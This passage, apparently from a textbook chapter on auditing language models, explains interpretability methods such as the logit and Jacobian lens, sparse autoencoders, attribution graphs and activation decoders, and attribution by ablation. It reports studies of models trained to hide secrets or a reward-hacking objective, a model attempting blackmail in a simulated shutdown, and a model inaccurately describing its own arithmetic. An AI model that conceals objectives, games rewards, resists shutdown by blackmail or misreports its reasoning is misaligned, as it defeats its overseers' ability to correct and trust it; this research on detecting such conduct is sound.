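A probe trained to detect landmarks in Egypt won't reveal a secret instruction in the same activations. Other methods turn activations into words or lists of concepts without a question chosen in advance, so an auditor can use them to find things nobody suspected. These methods all require white-box access, and without labels to check against, it is harder to tell whether their findings are correct.

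### The logit lens

The simplest of these methods reuses the matrix $W_U$ with which the model scores tokens after its last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If "Egypt" is near the top halfway through the question about the Kharga Oasis, the model probably represents the country, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The method requires no training and only one matrix multiplication per layer.

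The logit lens works because every layer adds to the same running total. But an intermediate layer may not represent "Egypt" in the same direction that the last layer uses to output the word. If later layers convert one direction into the other, applying the lens to the earlier layer gives unrelated words. This happens most often in the early layers, so a list of unrelated words from an early layer is weak evidence that the model represents nothing of interest there.

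### Sparse autoencoders

The logit lens can name only single tokens, and many features, such as "this statement is sarcastic", don't correspond to one. Sparse autoencoders are more flexible. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which is meant to undo superposition. It has an encoder and a decoder:

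$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder produces a long list $f$ with one entry per feature, and the function $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by that feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

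with every column of $W_d$ kept at length one. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rewards using few features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The three arrows from the earlier example of superposition show why the penalty is necessary. Because they add up to zero, an activation equal to $f_1$ also equals $2f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, and both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for the first description and 0.4 for the second, so training favors the one with a single active feature.

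The autoencoder's features have no labels, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common, or have another language model do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in this way, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic, which published both studies, describes some of the features in the larger model as relevant to safety.

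The main difficulty in an audit is the amount of output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, because the autoencoder treats every token separately. Many of the features track syntax or particular words. To address this, researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Their results are preliminary. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest ordinary per-token features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less specific. Using them, the judge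 picked the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025, are an attempt to show this for a single prompt. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute. Substituting it for those layers gives a "replacement model" built from interpretable features.
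2. They run the prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. With these fixed, each feature affects later ones in proportion to its activation. The researchers calculate the effects and draw them as arrows between features.
4. They remove the weakest arrows, group similar features and label the groups.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question with the same structure as the one about the Kharga Oasis. The model answered "Austin" without writing any steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features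 then both activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model retrieves the state and then uses it.

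The arithmetic case shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but it is not the one the graph showed. The model presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add separately.

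Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected from these successes, and even in them the graph captures only part of the mechanism. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, although later work has begun to add this. An auditor who needs an explanation for one particular answer will probably not get one with this method.

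### Concepts that stay out of the output

A cheaper way to find intermediate steps like "Texas" is to correct the main fault of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the last layer's vectors, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

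$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The matrix translates the directions used at layer $\ell$ into those used at the final layer. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that the model is in a position to say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives interpretable words in earlier layers.

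For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers.

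Gurnee and colleagues call the content that the lens picks out a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for reasoning and report. In the models, it typically consists of about 25 active directions and accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Despite its small size, it had a large effect on answers in a test with 90 questions. The researchers represented the unspoken step in each question by a vector of average activations and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the workspace.

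The rest of the computation can produce correct answers without the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest workspace directions at every token, across enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, hardly changed, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens may therefore never show a fact that the model only needs to recognize.

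The lens can also reveal something about the model's situation that its answer does not. In one test, a simulated company plans to shut down the model, which has found material it could use for blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed directions of this kind, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

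Anthropic published the study with commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. But the lens lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider" and "legs" could belong to different thoughts. It splits "prompt injection" into two tokens and may miss concepts that no single token expresses. Some lists make no sense to a reader, and nearly all of those from the first third of the layers are noise.

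### Decoders that answer questions

An auditor given a list of words still has to work out what they mean together. A decoder instead describes activations in sentences. It is a language model that takes activations from another model, called the target, as part of its input.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders that answer questions. The input consists of a layer number, one or more activation vectors and an ordinary question, such as whether a text is positive. The vectors replace no words. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector $v_i$, and at an early layer the researchers add the vector to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that position:

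$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This scales every vector to the length of the activation it joins, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone they specified. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text the target has read. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which works with any text because it needs no labels. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end processor. The auditor can ask about anything, including subjects that never came up in training, and gets an answer in plain language.

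The auditor needs no labeled examples but still has to think of a question, which can be as broad as "What is the model trying to do?" When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. A leading question also gives the oracle material for a plausible answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often guess wrong without any sign of doubt.

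### Decoders that describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without the question. Their system consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the difference between the original $h$ and the reconstruction:

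$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

$V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The second quantity is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it always reproduces the activation exactly.

The structure is the same as a sparse autoencoder's, with text in place of the list of features. The loss does not require the text to be readable, and some early runs ended in gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the fraction of variance recovered to about 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions.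 This raised the fraction to 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions still missed at least a fifth of the variance.

The descriptions can suggest an explanation the auditor had not considered, because nobody has to ask a question first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the answer began, and referred to the user as a native speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

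The method takes a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading one activation requires generating up to 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Checking that the decoder has not invented its answer

A fluent description could come from the activation, from the decoder's general knowledge, or from the text the target was reading. In the last case, called text inversion, the decoder recovers the input text from the activation and interprets it as any reader would, so the answer shows nothing about the target beyond its input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

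One test is to ask about information that is in the weights but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, including their favorite foods and sports. They gave each model only a sentence with the person's name, passed the activations to the oracle and asked it about the rest. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles must have read some of this information from the activations, since a name alone doesn't reveal a favorite food, but they missed most of it. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions. As in Elhelo and colleagues' experiments, the knowledge was available in one format but not in another, which may have made it harder for the oracle to find.

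Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims in the descriptions against the text that the target had read. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training did not reduce that share. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

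They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code, in which case the descriptions would not mean what they appear to mean. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its parts or translating it into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words.

None of these checks shows that the target uses what the description mentions, so the researchers edited descriptions and turned them back into activations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words to match, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions. The rhyme then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, the prompt indicated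 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The edit contained no numbers, so it cannot have worked just by making the words it contained more likely.

A second method can also confirm a description. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same.

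Researchers have no right answer against which to check claims about what the model takes its situation to be, so they can only check whether the descriptions change when the circumstances do. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated that Claude represented being under evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions indicated this no more often, and in some cases less often. This supports using such figures to compare tests, but 26% does not measure how often the model recognizes a test, because the figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample.

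### Planted secrets

The clearest tests use a model with known hidden content. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
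- The side-instruction model receives an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in three sentences. It follows the instruction without revealing it.
- The gender model gives advice that fits a user of one gender and denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first confirmed that each model had learned its secret. They then used a smaller language model as the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange and the output of one method. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. With only two options for gender, random guessing would be right half the time.

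The most successful black-box methods started the model's reply for it or had it continue the user's side of the conversation, so that its training in secrecy applied less. Both succeeded over 90% of the time on the side instruction and the user's gender. Ordinary trick questions did little because the models had been trained against them. The successful methods need an interface that accepts partly written text, so an auditor with only a standard chat window could not use them.

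The internal methods, based on the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped the auditor with these two secrets, but less than the best black-box methods did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, so the internal methods can't detect it. On ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to respond, these methods raised the auditor's success in most settings. The researchers also applied them to the original model as a control, similar to the random labels used for probes. This helped only with the side instruction, which the original model could partly decode, so the useful signal came mostly from the planted content.

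Nearly every method failed on the taboo word when the auditor asked about it directly. Training had strongly suppressed that one English token, and the black-box methods improved when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Karvonen and colleagues later tried their oracles on the same secrets, with a single question and no further training. They found the taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the side instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The simple black-box methods still did much better on the side instruction, so an auditor of these models should try them first, even with access to the weights.

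### A model with a hidden objective

A hidden objective is harder to find than a hidden word, because the auditor has to explain a pattern of behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with such an objective. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

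Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference. Searching the data helped a great deal, because the invented documents described the biases openly.

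Later experiments used a language model as the auditor and a version of the target based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier auditors of this kind had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text, so an autoencoder may work partly as a search engine for its own training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their decoder and a sparse autoencoder only on general text. According to Anthropic, auditors with the decoder and no access to the training data found the objective 12–15% of the time, while auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. Successful auditors usually noticed a detail, such as chocolate in a recipe, and then found descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models.

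However, the decoder started as a copy of the target, so it had inherited what the target learned from the invented documents, even though they were not in its own training text. It also had to read the right layer. Its descriptions mentioned reward models when it read a layer just before the middle of the model, but only individual biases when it read one two-thirds of the way through. Auditors who could search the collection containing the invented documents found them almost at once, and the decoder gave them no further advantage.

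Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not find them at either position where the Jacobian lens had. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have seen them among mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might not have noticed them.

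### Are planted secrets easier to find?

Critics can object that researchers plant secrets in models in a way that makes them easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples pushes a model repeatedly in one direction, and the effect may appear in its activations even during unrelated tasks. Knowledge from ordinary training, such as the location of the Kharga Oasis, should appear only when it is relevant.

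Cywiński and colleagues provide direct evidence for this objection. In an earlier draft of their study, they trained the taboo and gender models without adding unrelated conversations, which biased the activations toward the secret and made internal methods unrealistically effective on the taboo word. In the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated examples as examples of the secret, and the internal methods largely failed on direct questions about the word. The methods' earlier success had depended heavily on how the researchers trained the secret into the models. The appearance of "reward" and "bias" during a multiplication problem may have a similar cause, or it could be a real effect of training a model to pursue one aim everywhere.

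Planting can also make information harder to find. The invented biographies were easy to get by asking but hard to read from the activations, perhaps because the models had learned them in a form that worked for only some kinds of question. Models with planted secrets have been trained to deny them, whereas a model will usually state an ordinary fact when asked. Success rates on planted secrets therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on success rates for other knowledge.

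Some results concern ordinary training. The models learned about Texas and spiders from their general training data, and researchers confirmed both findings by changing the activations. Nobody planted the faulty translations behind the answers in Russian. But in all these cases, the model was using the information when its activations were read. An auditor therefore still has to find a prompt that makes the model use the content, and none of the methods can list everything the weights contain.

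Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that develop over several stages of training to be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract, but they did not test this. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with probes would make a useful test for decoders, because it came from ordinary training and the right answers are known.

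## What attention and citations show about the use of visible text

An auditor can read a document in a model's prompt without a decoder, but establishing that the model used it to answer is harder. Removing or changing the text gives better evidence of use than attention weights, which record the positions each head took information from, or the citations that many products attach to their answers. Although both seem to show that the model used the document, neither is reliable by itself.

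### What an attention weight measures

An attention weight $\alpha_t$ is the share that position $t$ gets in a head's output $o$. For the query $q$ at the end of a question, and the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ at the positions so far, the weights and the output are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Suppose a head reads only three tokens, "capital", "is" and "Cairo". In this invented example, the fourth column gives the amount by which each value would raise the score for the answer "Cairo" if it had all the weight:

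| Token | $q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}$ | Weight | Effect at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| is | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.54 |

A display that colors words by their attention weight would highlight "is", but "Cairo" contributes about three-quarters of the total. The weights depend only on queries and keys, as *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) points out, so they carry no information about the values. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction that accounts for the size of the transformed vectors.

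Even after that correction, a high weight on "is" may have little to do with the word itself, because after the first layers the vector at that position also contains information from earlier tokens. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer also has 1,152 attention weights for each pair of positions, and later layers can cancel what a head adds.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

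Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly used an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions and applies a single layer of attention at the end. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

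For the first test, they deleted each word in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. They also calculated gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, $\tau$ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts it was at most 0.14. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, the gradient figure for film reviews rose to 0.65, which suggests that the weak agreement was largely due to the mixing of information between words.

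In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the network had given a high weight to "waste". They searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones but preserved the prediction. The new weights emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

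Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second because Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each review, whereas a real network computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights, and had acknowledged that the network might be unlikely to do so.

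Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to make predictions $\hat{y}_a$ close to the original predictions $\hat{y}_b$, but with attention weights $\alpha_a$ that differ from the original weights $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalizes differences between the predictions, the second rewards differences between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The search succeeded on all four datasets tested, although the weights it found were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

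They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 when all words had equal weight, and only 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. Two other checks weakened the case against attention. On two news tasks, networks did almost as well with equal weights, so results on these tasks are weak evidence for or against attention. On one medical dataset, retraining from a different random starting point changed the weights considerably for some patients.

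Both sides' main findings are compatible. Attention weights contain information about importance, but they agree poorly with other measures, and networks with quite different attention weights can make the same predictions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and similarly found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. None of these studies tested the large transformers in use today, which have many layers of attention instead of one.

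### Copying heads

Some attention heads in transformers perform one specific function, which makes their weights easier to interpret. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a document contains the name "Mira Tolland" and "Mira" appears again later, the head at the second "Mira" attends to "Tolland" and raises its score as the next word. It can find the right position because a head in an earlier layer has already added information to the vector at "Tolland" that "Mira" came before it. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data.

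In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words instead of single tokens. These concept-level heads attend to the ends of multi-token words, and models also use them to translate words. Models need the token-level heads to copy text exactly, for example when it is nonsense. When the researchers ablated these token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

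A model can take an answer from a document without repeating its wording. An auditor who looks only for matching phrases, or only at token-level copying heads, will miss these cases.

### Attribution by ablation

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to remove it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. They split the context into sources, usually sentences, and save the model's original answer.
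2. They remove a random selection of sources, write down which ones remain as a list $v$ of ones and zeros, and record the probability $f(v)$ that the model now gives to the original answer.
3. They repeat this and fit a linear model, with a penalty that pushes most of the scores to zero:

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

4. They use $w_i$ as the attribution score of source $i$.

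The left-hand side, called the logit, can take any value, so it suits a linear model better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences affected the answer. The method requires output probabilities but no access to the weights.

As an invented example, ask a model "Who is the mayor of Harnley?" and give it four passages about this fictional town:

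1. Mira Tolland is the mayor of Harnley.
2. Mira Tolland chairs the Harnley town council.
3. Harnley has a market on Thursdays.
4. Harnley lies on a river.

Suppose the logit for "Mira Tolland" is $-4 + 6v_1 + 2v_2$. With all four passages, the logit is 4, which gives a probability of 98%. Removing passage 1 lowers the probability to 12%, and removing passage 2 lowers it to 88%. Removing passage 3 or 4 has no effect. The linear model fits perfectly and gives the scores 6, 2, 0 and 0.

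Now change passage 2 to "Harnley's mayor is Mira Tolland." Either of the first two passages is enough for the answer, so the logit is 4 if at least one of them remains and −4 if both are gone. Removing one passage at a time changes nothing, and every passage appears unimportant. Random ablation does better because it sometimes removes both. When passage 1 is present, the logit is always 4. When it is absent, passage 2 remains half the time, and the average is 0. Passage 1 therefore gets a score of 4, and so does passage 2. With no penalty and all 16 combinations of passages, the fitted formula is $-2 + 4v_1 + 4v_2$:

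| Passages 1 and 2 | True logit | True probability | Fitted logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both present | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |
| one present | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% |
| neither present | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |

The scores correctly pick out both passages, but the formula wrongly predicts that removing just one will lower the probability, because a linear model cannot represent the fact that either passage is enough on its own. If there are only a few ablations and the two passages happen to be kept or removed together in most of them, the penalty may also attribute the effect of both to one. Auditors should therefore remove passages with similar content as a group.

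Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages can be added, also give 4 to each copy. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that computing them is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so duplicates are probably common in practice.

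A model's memory can hide its use of a passage, just as a duplicate passage can. When asked for the capital of Egypt, the model may still give "Cairo" a probability of 98% with every passage removed. All the scores are then zero, even if the model took the answer from the document in the original run. Unlike a duplicate passage, the model's memory can't be removed by editing the prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their method, ContextCite, with several alternatives on two models and three datasets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them. Attention weights averaged over all heads did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attackers can hide instructions in a document to control a model's answer. ContextCite identified such instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

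### Attention weights calibrated by ablation

Repeating the ablations for every answer is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used ablations to learn which attention heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores source $i$ as

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{i,\ell h}$$

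where $a_{i,\ell h}$ is the attention that the head gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The researchers choose the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of ablations on a set of training examples. A new answer then needs no further ablations.

One example shows why AT2 needs separate coefficients for the attention heads. Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a football player's shortest field goal in a match report. A head in layer 19 gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the player's three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for each answer, and was several times faster. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to predict which regions of an image affect a model's output.

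This partly resolves the dispute from 2019. Attention can be a good guide to influence once ablations have shown which heads to rely on. But AT2 needs access to the attention weights, and because it is trained to predict the effects of ablations, it probably also works poorly when passages are duplicated or the model already knows the facts.

### When the document and the weights disagree

To set up a knowledge conflict, researchers first ask a question without a document to check whether the model can answer it correctly, and then supply a document with a different answer of the same type. Without the first step, the results can be misread. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that some small models never gave a book's author from memory in place of the one in the document, but only because they could not name any of the authors without the document.

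Studies differ widely on how often models follow a document that conflicts with their memory. Augenstein reports that models often ignore such documents, whereas the models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a single false sentence almost every time. In that paper, Jeripity Venkata attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers wrote their documents. In one earlier experiment, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Another experiment used newly written, fluent passages, which models followed about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name, which may make the false answer less plausible. The two experiments were also several years apart, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

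How well known a fact is also affects whether a model adopts a document's answer, at least once the model has stated its own. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Llama 4 Maverick replaced its answer with the document's in 84.6% of cases for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones. Fame made little difference for four of the five models when they saw the document without answering first.

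Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of answers from memory. Seventeen of the models also answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not. Further training after the main run made some models more likely to follow the statement and others less likely.

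Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a plain question changed one model's reliance on memory by at least 80 percentage points. Inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In some other models, the same filler lowered it by more than 25 points. The choice between memory and document therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an auditor should test with the prompts the product uses. Whoever writes the document can also influence the choice. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes optimized text that, when added to a false passage, made models accept nearly all the false answers they had resisted on one benchmark.

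Research suggests that both attention heads and feed-forward layers affect whether a model uses the visible text. According to Jeripity Venkata, earlier studies found some heads that mostly pass on remembered facts and others that mostly pass on information from the prompt. Copying heads can fail to retain what they attended to, and feed-forward layers can overwrite it with stored knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also identified specific heads and feed-forward layers that help the model use retrieved text. But Fouilhé and colleagues describe work in which "memory heads" and "context heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. Changing a single head's activations is therefore not a dependable way to make a model rely on one source over the other.

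### Written reasoning about a conflict

A model's written reasoning might show which source it chose and why. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones. The eight models included versions of Claude and Gemini with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Each question came with a false answer from a supposed source, and the models were told to write their reasoning, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer.

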